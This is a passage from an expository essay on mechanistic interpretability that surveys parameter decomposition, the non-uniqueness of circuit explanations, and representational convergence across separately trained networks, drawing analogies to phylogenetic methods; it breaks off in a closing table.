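Despite the merging, this targeted method passed a demanding test. In a twelve-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write directions within two pairs of pieces. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions elsewhere hardly changed. They had not trained the decomposition to allow such swaps, and they tried only these two pairs. The result is strong evidence that the pieces are causally accurate for those prompts, but it gives no evidence that 77 is the right number.

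Under the forum post that announced VPD, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader raised the related worry that the method seems to rely on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, while the most important circuits may matter for many. VPD can find pieces that matter for many tokens, since the query and key pieces behind attention to recent tokens matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. But VPD almost never tries removing a piece that is almost always important, so the third demand hardly tests it, and its exact direction may be as arbitrary as the axes of the identity matrix.

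### Repeatable but less faithful

The most repeatable method in the table is the per-layer transcoder trained on activations, at 0.81. It has less freedom than VPD because it must reproduce an MLP's entire output, including activity that later layers ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and found that these transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than VPD did with a similar number of active parts. They admit the comparison is somewhat unfair, since only VPD was trained on the model's predictions.

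They therefore also trained transcoders on the predictions, some with clean inputs from the original model and others with inputs that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. When tested on clean inputs, the best clean-input transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with about 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. When the inputs contained earlier errors, clean-input transcoders raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD's figure barely changed. The transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another instead of computing what each MLP computes. They were also less repeatable than the ones trained on activations, so repeatability and faithfulness don't always trade off.

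Singular value decomposition, an old technique from linear algebra, illustrates the difference between the two properties. It also writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, and it gives the same pieces every time, apart from their signs, unless two of them are equally strong. But it requires the read directions to be at right angles to one another, and likewise the write directions, and it ignores which inputs need which piece. On a small transformer, Christensen and Riggs Smith found that parameter decomposition could match the network's output with fewer pieces than singular value decomposition. Singular value decomposition is repeatable because of how it is defined, so its repeatability is not evidence about the network's mechanisms.

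### How removable the unimportant pieces are

VPD's main claim to faithfulness is that nobody can do much damage by removing pieces it calls unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with new adversaries, which had to use the same removals on a whole batch of 128 texts. They measured the KL divergence between the original predictions and the damaged ones:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence |
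|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed everything from the same model except the pieces it uses for CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages. The stripped model's divergence on other languages was 2 or more, and on English text it tended to predict "the" repeatedly. So by 80 steps, the search has found removals that ruin the model, all involving only pieces that VPD had marked as unimportant.

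Bushnaq and colleagues think they can improve on this, but they don't want perfect robustness. A network may hold many circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little noise. Suppose there are 100 of them, each adding 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total is typically about 0.1, positive or negative, but an adversary who removes the negative half leaves a total of about 0.5. A strict reading of the third demand would then require calling all 100 circuits important, which nobody would want to do.

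They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which removals people are realistically going to make when they study or edit a model. This is sensible advice, but it partly supports the conventionalist, because whether a piece counts as unimportant then depends on what someone plans to do with the network as well as on the network itself. A realist can reply that the size of each piece's effect is a fact and that only the cut-off is a choice. Bushnaq and colleagues come close to this reply when they say that the inactive circuits really are somewhat involved in the output, and propose measuring importance on a continuous scale.

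### What should be short, and whether there is one answer

VPD looks for a short description of the weights that matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a proxy, because they want a short description of the computation. The two can differ because of a neuron's activation function. Suppose one piece adds −1 to a neuron's total, another adds 2, and the activation function turns negative totals into zero. The pieces would give 0 and 2 separately, but together they give 1. A list of the active pieces leaves out this interaction, so a decomposition with a short list could still have very complicated interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no general, principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is. Researchers still have to decide what to describe when they use description length, which seemed to be an improvement on counting active latents.

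They are also unsure that a network has one correct set of mechanisms, and think it quite possible that there is "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all of them faithful. They add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks. They argue that networks learn well because so many settings of the weights work. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because many settings may do a task equally well without any one of them dividing into parts in more than one way.

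Redundancy is a more direct reason for doubt. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number, randomly switching off one or the other of its two attention layers so that each learned to copy the number alone. The decomposition then missed many of the attention pieces, and there were preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS circuit. Suppose two mechanisms each suffice for some input. Calling either one important and the other removable meets all of VPD's requirements, because the output is right with or without the removable one. Calling both important would be more informative, but it goes against the requirement to have as few important pieces as possible.

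## How many explanations fit the same network

If a network has two mechanisms that each suffice for some input, two researchers could each find a different one, confirm it by experiment and publish different explanations of the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own criteria rule this out. They call uniqueness under fixed criteria "identifiability", a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and modelling assumptions allow only one value for each parameter. They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

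Researchers search for explanations in two ways. Some find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then work out what each of its neurons computes. Others propose an algorithm that could do the task, then look for the parts of the network that hold the algorithm's intermediate values. They use interchange interventions to check that they have found the right parts.

### Swapping values between two runs

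Suppose a network is given two pairs of shapes and must output "yes" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (call this value v), does the same for the second pair, and compares the results. A researcher suspects that a certain set of activations, h, holds the value of v.

The researcher picks a base input x, say circle, circle, square, star. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". The researcher also picks a donor input x′ whose first pair does not match. If we run the algorithm on the base but give v its value from the donor, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "yes". The researcher then does the same to the network, by running it on the base and overwriting h with its values from the donor. The intervention succeeds if the network's answer N agrees with the algorithm's answer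 A:

N(x, h ← h(x′)) = A(x, v ← v(x′))

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and donor pairs for which this holds. A score of 1 means h and v have the same effect in every swap. This is better evidence than a correlation between h and v, because activations the network never uses could correlate with v, but swapping them would not change the output.

### Forty-five thousand readings of one small network

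Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

The network was small enough to test every circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly by themselves. The next step was to try to read each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count any activation above 0 as true, the neuron is an OR gate. If we count only 2 as true, it is an AND gate. Later neurons rule out some of these readings, because each neuron must work as a gate that takes its inputs from the gates before it. Even so, each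 circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 across the 85 circuits.

They also searched in the other direction, starting with just two candidate algorithms and looking for ways to place each one in the network. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, counting only placements where every interchange intervention succeeds and leaving out redundant versions of the same placement. Both algorithms had perfect mappings.

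The figure of 85 probably overstates the problem, since a circuit with one extra idle connection counts as a new circuit. XOR also has only four inputs, which leaves few ways to tell rival explanations apart. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because the algorithms compute different intermediate values and both passed every swap.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training on more tasks reduced the number of explanations, as one would expect if it leaves a network less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after about four tasks. In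 a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Their doubt seems right, since parsimony and sparse dictionaries can both lead to a wrong answer.

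### When the map does the work

In the XOR experiments, each mapping tied a variable to ranges of activation in particular neurons. Researchers often allow less restricted mappings. They train an "alignment map" that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between runs, and convert the result back. Most require the map to be linear, such as a rotation.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, for any algorithm for a task and any network that does the task, some alignment map gives a perfect score. The proof's main assumptions are fairly mild: a layer's activations still differ for every input, and some setting of them can produce each output. An unrestricted map can then recover the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap,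 it can pick activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. Because the map can do the algorithm's computation itself, a perfect score is not evidence of how the network does the task.

Their experiments went further than the proof by also aligning an algorithm with networks that could not do the task. The task was indirect object identification, in which a language model has to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the name "Juana". Flexible maps scored 100% on Pythia models whose weights were still random. A linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

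Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn the intuition that this favours linear maps into a formal argument. They offer a more promising check, testing the map on new cases. A flexible map they tested scored poorly on names that were not in its training data. Beyond that check, the limit on the map is another simplicity criterion that the researcher supplies, and the XOR results show that even a strict limit can leave many explanations.

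### Which neurons turn Scar into Simba

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, following a demonstration by Goodfire. Qwen3-32B had answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but it answered "Simba" when Goodfire's researchers removed a group of 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. The demonstration shows that the group matters, but not how many of its neurons had to be removed to change the answer, or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

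Yavuz asked three smaller models two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba, to the right one, while random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. In the *Lion King* case, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Often two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer:

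| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by each of two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were less common when the model was confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the intermediate one. Among the questions that all 12 neurons could flip, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz picked the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results for Qwen, and so calls this finding exploratory.

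Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so suppose each of the 12 lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If it starts at 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven share at least two. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. Separate subsets are therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms, since a single mechanism with a much larger effect than it needs to flip the answer would also have them.

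Flipping the answer is also imperfect evidence that the neurons carry the intermediate answer. When Yavuz copied in activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin typically fell by 85% to 92%, so part of the effect came from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba". In an earlier experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, so the neurons apparently held nothing specific to the question.

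### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found stronger evidence in GPT-2: two whole circuits for indirect object identification that hardly overlap. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit still got every name right. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 connections.

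Earlier researchers had found "backup" attention heads in GPT-2, which do little until someone disables the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ because all are active in normal operation. Their test does not quite show this, because it measures what a circuit can do with everything else set to zero, which may differ from what it contributes when the whole network is running.

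A circuit of three connections also gets 86.7% of the names right. It carries the words into one attention head but gives the head no information about which words to attend to, so the head probably averages over all of them. If the head lowers a name's score each time the name occurs, the repeated name ends up with a lower score than the other name, which is the right answer. A circuit could pass the test with a shortcut like this even if the full network relies on something else.

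Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the three connections is indispensable, since removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more. But removing any two lowers it to about 31%, and searches that excluded all three found no circuit above 80%. Such searches did succeed when the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names, but the split made the task easier, because the right name is always in the same position within each half and a circuit could copy whatever name is there.

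A gentler test gave a unique answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) left the network running normally and replaced only the outputs of chosen attention heads at the last word with those from a donor prompt that had a different answer. In each of five models with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, exactly one pair of the 144 heads transferred the donor's answer more than 90% of the time. In GPT-2 small, it took three heads. The result depends on the threshold, because at 95% it also took three heads in some of the five models. The test also covers only the last step of the task, whereas Chen and colleagues looked for circuits that do all of it.

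He and colleagues point out that "some pair of heads is enough" and "no smaller set is enough" need very different amounts of evidence. One example proves the first claim, but the second requires ruling out every smaller set. In larger language models, they needed between 32 and about 45,000 interventions to show that some small set is enough, and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out every pair. This may be one reason claims of uniqueness so often go untested.

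### What a consensus would keep

Systematists often face ties too, because several trees can need the same number of changes. Suppose a biologist has five species and two traits that their common ancestor lacked. A, B, C and D have one of the traits and E does not. A and B also have the other trait, while C and E lack it, and D is a fossil too damaged to tell. Five trees then tie at two changes each, and differ only in where they put D:

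| Position of D | Groups in the tree |
|---|---|
| Next to A | AD, ABD, ABCD |
| Next to B | BD, ABD, ABCD |
| Next to the pair A and B | AB, ABD, ABCD |
| Next to C | AB, CD, ABCD |
| Outside A, B and C | AB, ABC, ABCD |

A strict consensus tree keeps only the groups that appear in every tied tree. Here it keeps ABCD and leaves everything within it unresolved, even though all five trees put A closer to B than to C. A majority-rule consensus tree keeps the groups that appear in more than half of the trees, which are AB, ABD and ABCD. It recovers AB but also places the fossil, D, with A and B, which no trait supports. ABD has a majority only because three of the five possible positions for D are on the side of the tree with A and B.

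A strict consensus of circuits would keep only the connections that all of them share. Chen and colleagues ran their search 20 times. The circuits had roughly a thousand connections each, but only 20 were common to all of them. With the penalty on overlap, the number fell to 11. Those 11 connections were still enough to get more than 90% of the names right.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of consensus on a simpler task, repeating a sequence of words the model has just seen. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models under five conditions, four with words of different frequencies and one with a mixture. The connections common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. The connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining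 gap in every model but the smallest.

Strict consensus can fail for circuits because the connections they all share may not form a working circuit. Suppose a signal can travel through connection P or connection Q, and each search keeps whichever one it tries last. Some circuits then contain P and others Q, so their intersection contains neither and can't carry the signal. By contrast, a strict consensus tree keeps only the groupings that all its source trees share, so it is correct if any of them is. Majority rule works better for circuits, but the same search algorithm produced all of these, so a connection may recur because of the algorithm rather than the network, just as ABD recurred for a reason unrelated to the fossil.

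Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their circuits are versions of one mechanism. In the largest model, repeated searches under the same condition found circuits that shared only 21% to 27% of their connections, yet each circuit did as well on the others' test data as on its own. Different methods could perform equally well, but they also found that they could swap internal activations between conditions. As a control, they trained small transformers to use one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference.

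But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mostly varied the input words and kept the method of analysis fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports an experiment in which varying seven choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. So different circuits may be versions of one mechanism in some cases but not in others, and researchers have to test each case.

### Whether the rivals conflict

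A realist can accept much of this evidence by treating redundancy as a fact about the network. If a signal can travel through P or Q, an explanation that includes only P is incomplete. Joshi and colleagues suggest a related standard, in which evidence identifies a class of explanations that it cannot distinguish, rather than a single true one. A researcher could then claim whatever those explanations have in common, such as that Yavuz's 12 neurons together push the model towards "Simba". This works less well for the XOR network, where the rival algorithms share little beyond the function they compute. It is also unclear how well this would work for VPD, whose pieces vary with the random seed.

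Some competing explanations may be compatible because they describe different levels, as accounts of organs and cells do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues this for neurons, features and circuits. This point does not reconcile the competing explanations for XOR, though, because Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations of the same kind.

Deciding whether two explanations are the same also requires a choice of level. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count. On a scale where 1 means that two procedures are indistinguishable from the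 networks' internal activations, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting ones. So there are six explanations at a fine level and two at a coarse one. Sun and Toneva found that a definition of equivalence that ignores the level has pathological results, so they included the level in their definition of an interpretation. As with dictionary size, a realist can reply that the network determines the answer once the level is fixed. The XOR network is a problem for that reply, because Méloux and colleagues had fixed the level and still found thousands of explanations.

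Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters that an explanation is unique. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Similarly, anyone who wants only to predict the XOR network's output can use any of the 45,543 readings. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to remove a behaviour. Disabling one circuit may not stop the behaviour if another can produce it, and someone whose explanation covers only the first circuit has no warning of this.

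## Similar mechanisms in separately trained networks

When many explanations fit one network, researchers can compare it with others. A mechanism found in several networks, each trained from different random starting weights, is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the similarity may have little to do with how the networks compute. Biologists have a similar problem, because two species can inherit a shared trait from a common ancestor or evolve it separately.

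### How biologists test a likeness

Biologists test for homology in two steps, which the zoologist Mario de Pinna named in 1991. In the first, "primary homology", a biologist compares the structure, position and development of two traits and proposes that they are the same. The proposal becomes "secondary homology" if it passes a comparison with other traits. To make that comparison, the biologist puts the trait on the evolutionary tree that all the traits together support and counts how many times it must have changed.

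Among six animals, the accepted evolutionary tree pairs a bee with a spider, a bird with a crocodile, and a bat with a mouse, and joins the last two pairs as vertebrates. One change on this tree explains which animals have backbones. Explaining which ones fly takes three changes, because each pair contains one flier. Either flight evolved three times, or the descendants of a flying ancestor lost it three times. The animals' wings are very different, which favours three origins.

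The consistency index turns this count into a score:

consistency index = fewest changes the trait could need on any tree / changes it needs on this tree

A two-state trait can always fit some tree with one change, so backbones score 1 and flight scores 1/3. To score a whole table of characters, biologists add up the numerators and divide by the sum of the denominators. The ten characters from the earlier parsimony example score 10/14, or 0.71, on the tree that needs 14 changes and 10/19, or 0.53, on the tree that needs 19.

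The numerator is the same for every tree, so the most parsimonious tree always has the highest index. The test can therefore favor a false tree, as parsimony can. In Felsenstein's example, the characters that split the species two against two give the false tree an expected index of about 0.67 and the true tree 0.58. The test is also slightly circular, because the trait being tested helped to choose the tree. Biologists can avoid this by building the tree from separate evidence such as DNA. Steel (2018) notes in *Tracing evolutionary links between species* that DNA shows fungi are more closely related to animals than to plants.

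### Separate training and shared ancestry

Two networks trained from separate starting weights have no common ancestor, so any similarity between them is convergence. This convergence is the main evidence that a task imposes a particular solution. In biology, convergence makes it harder to classify species by ancestry, because distant relatives can look closely related. But biologists sometimes use it as evidence too. For example, they infer from the separately evolved eyes of octopuses and vertebrates that a lens is a good way to form an image.

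Networks can also inherit mechanisms. Developers often fine-tune one base model in several ways, training it further from its existing weights, and the resulting models may share a mechanism because the base model had it. Suppose a mechanism appears in every network if the task requires it, and in 30% of networks if it doesn't. Finding the mechanism in one network favours the view that the task requires it by 1/0.3, or about 3.3 to 1. Finding it in two separately trained networks raises the ratio to 1/0.09, or about 11 to 1. If fine-tuning always preserves whatever the base model had, finding the mechanism in two fine-tuned versions of one base model leaves the ratio at 3.3 to 1. If fine-tuning sometimes removes unneeded mechanisms, finding it in both versions adds some evidence, but less than finding it in a second, separately trained base model would. Researchers who have the base model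 can check for inheritance by looking for the mechanism there.

There is also a general argument for expecting convergence. Rosa Cao, a philosopher, and Daniel Yamins, a neuroscientist, called it the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the fewer the ways of doing it, so the more likely it is that two systems that succeed do it alike. In its simplest form it is a point of logic. Take a fixed collection of possible networks, and let S(T) be those that can do task T. The networks that can do both T and a further task U are

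S(T and U) = S(T) ∩ S(U)

which can't be a larger set than S(T). However, people usually give harder tasks to larger networks, so the collection doesn't stay fixed, and Méloux and colleagues found that widening a network multiplied its explanations. A smaller set of solutions also needn't be a more uniform one. If a million solutions of two kinds shrink to ten, there may still be five of each kind.

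### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have compared separately trained networks most closely on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 + 3 = 1. A 2023 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues found a network that appeared to do this by adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which weights both inputs equally. Networks of both kinds often placed each number *a* on a circle at an angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/59.

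In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates together. In the "pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint between 10 and 3 and the midpoint between 6 and 7 lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides, and both sums are 1. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is on. This fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. The network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings. The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

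clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Because of the extra factor, a pizza network should do worse on some differences between a and b. Zhong and colleagues checked this by removing all but one circle from each network. Accuracy then fell to zero at certain differences in the network with constant attention, but didn't depend on the difference in the network with ordinary attention. For the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for 75%. Changing the strength of attention or the width of the network changed which algorithm the trained networks used. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

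In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed that two seemingly different algorithms, learned from the same task and data, are both versions of a method related to the Chinese remainder theorem. Several whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Similarly, they argue, each neuron responds to a set of candidate answers spaced around the circle, and the network finds the answer where the sets overlap. They prove that the number of different spacings a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed that pattern.

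But their template covers any network whose neurons respond in smooth waves around the circle, and under their definition a neuron's set of candidates can be any size. Clocks and pizzas can both fit the template and still differ in detail, as Sun and Toneva's sorting procedures did.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the details match too. In a group of neurons that use the same circle, each neuron's total, before its activation function, is approximately

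cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are fixed for that neuron. If φ and φ′ are equal, the totals of the whole group depend on only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the sum of the two points, so the network is adding points as a pizza does. Across hundreds of networks, φ and φ′ nearly matched with either kind of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the group of neurons they plotted, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same disc as in the pizza network. They conclude that the clock, as first described, does not arise in practice.

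This is good evidence that the first-layer neurons work alike, but it does not by itself explain why the two networks behaved differently when they had only one circle left. A fourth design, which keeps the two inputs separate at first, produced a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family, because flattening the doughnut in the right way gives the disc. So the number of solutions to modular addition still depends partly on which differences a researcher chooses to ignore.

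### Two readings of the same neurons

The dispute over how networks perform group operations had a clearer outcome. Chughtai, Stander and Wu each explained it differently. In the usual example, the network receives x and y, two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects, and must name the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both in turn.

Chughtai and colleagues noticed that each neuron's weights combine entries from the matrices of one irreducible representation, which assigns a matrix to each reordering so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two reorderings. They proposed that the network multiplies the matrices for x and y and selects the answer whose matrix matches the product. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues noticed instead that a neuron's weights are nearly constant across a coset, such as all the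 reorderings that move the first object to third place, and they based their explanation on these cosets.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined. They proved that a neuron's weights have both patterns exactly when the weights have a third, in which the matrices only shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For five objects, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

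To test their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. For 45 of 100 networks, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks turned out not to fit the account. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have translated the coset account too pessimistically. They also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset account, this time on a network where it can't be true, and got similar results, so agreement with these interventions was weak evidence for an explanation.

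These networks had the same task and architecture, but only about half fit the most complete explanation. One group of exceptions had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a worse solution. Convergence may therefore be stronger among the networks that do the task best.

Wu and colleagues also explained the old puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The first needs at least 5 vectors and so 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. This bias toward fewer neurons comes from training, since no interpreter's simplicity criterion affected which representation the networks learned.

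### Numbers in language models

Networks can also look alike because their training data have a common pattern. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. Each number has an embedding, the list of values with which the model first represents it. Fu and colleagues found strong patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers across the embeddings of every model, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and across older word embeddings. They found the same patterns in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The count involves no network, so finding these patterns in two models is poor evidence that the models compute alike.

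They then used a linear probe to test whether the embeddings sorted numbers by last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, scored 78. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance, although its period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

For example, suppose the embedding of a number is its last digit plus the number formed by its other digits. The average embedding still rises with the last digit and drops back every ten numbers, which gives a pattern with period 10. But 19, 28 and 37 all have the embedding 10, so the embedding doesn't determine the last digit.

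Fu and colleagues traced the two results to different causes by changing the training text. When they replaced each number with one drawn at random from the overall frequencies, the periodic patterns remained but the probe's score fell to chance. When they swapped numbers between passages, the probe's score fell from 85 to 29. The patterns therefore depend only on the frequencies, while the sorting by last digit depends on the contexts in which numbers appear. The sorting also depends on the architecture, since the LSTM learned it once it had residual connections, which let information skip past a layer.

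Their experiments on addition also fit the idea of contravariance, that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. When transformers learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, two different training algorithms led to the same periods and nearly perfect probe scores. The results varied with the algorithm and the random seed when the sums were no greater than 999. Llama's tokenizer treats three digits as one token, so in long sums the network must compute each token modulo 1,000, which the short sums don't require. However, there were only two seeds for each setting, and one of the networks trained on short sums never learned to generalise.

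Difficulty alone can't explain the similarity, however. In six-digit addition, base 10 gave periods of 2, 5 and 10, and base 15 gave 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 the periods were arbitrary and the probes stayed at chance. Nothing suggests that base 16 is an easier task. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 can each be split into factors with no common divisor above 1, which lets a network work on each factor separately, but 16 can't be split this way. Networks may settle on the same way of dividing a task only if the task is demanding and can be divided conveniently.

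### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the much broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data, even pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Agreement between models trained on different kinds of data is stronger evidence for this than agreement between models trained on the same data, which might only have picked up the same quirks in that data.

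*Representational Convergence is not One Thing* explains why Huh and colleagues expect it. Some training methods make the similarity of two representations approximate how much more often the two things occur together than chance would predict:

log( P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) )

Captions lose a great deal of what happened. If captions and pictures both recorded events without losing anything, these values, and therefore the similarities, would be the same for both. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, the computer scientist Alexei Efros objects that people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

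Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counted how many items were on both lists. The overlap grew as the language models improved.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a much larger collection. The overlap for one pair of models fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a car to the only other car. In a large one, the vision model might match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to another about the same make.

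Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of this fall to the measure, which becomes finer in a larger collection because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it. Koepke and colleagues likewise found stable overlap when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept agreeing in the larger collections, so the finer test seems to show a real difference between pictures and text.

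Researchers also dispute whether the models agree on the overall arrangement of items or only on neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a common measure of overall arrangement rises with model width and the number of layers compared, even for unrelated data. After they corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions, the correlation between that measure and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

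Shi and colleagues reply that the drop can come from correcting the best score out of many pairs of layers. When they fixed the layer in advance, the overall measure still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports wider agreement by comparing trees that link all the items with the shortest total length. But such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared.

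None of these measures identifies a mechanism, because two models could place the same items close together using different computations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. It proposes a more modest reading, that models converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations.

### Telling the causes apart

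Two networks may appear to agree because they share a mechanism, because their training data share a structure, or because the researcher's tool gives the same form to whatever it analyses. Any experiment meant to separate these explanations has to change one of them at a time:

| Experiment | Shared mechanism | Only the data share a structure | The tool imposes the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the same networks with a tool that uses a different simplicity criterion | Agreement remains | Agreement remains | Agreement disappears |
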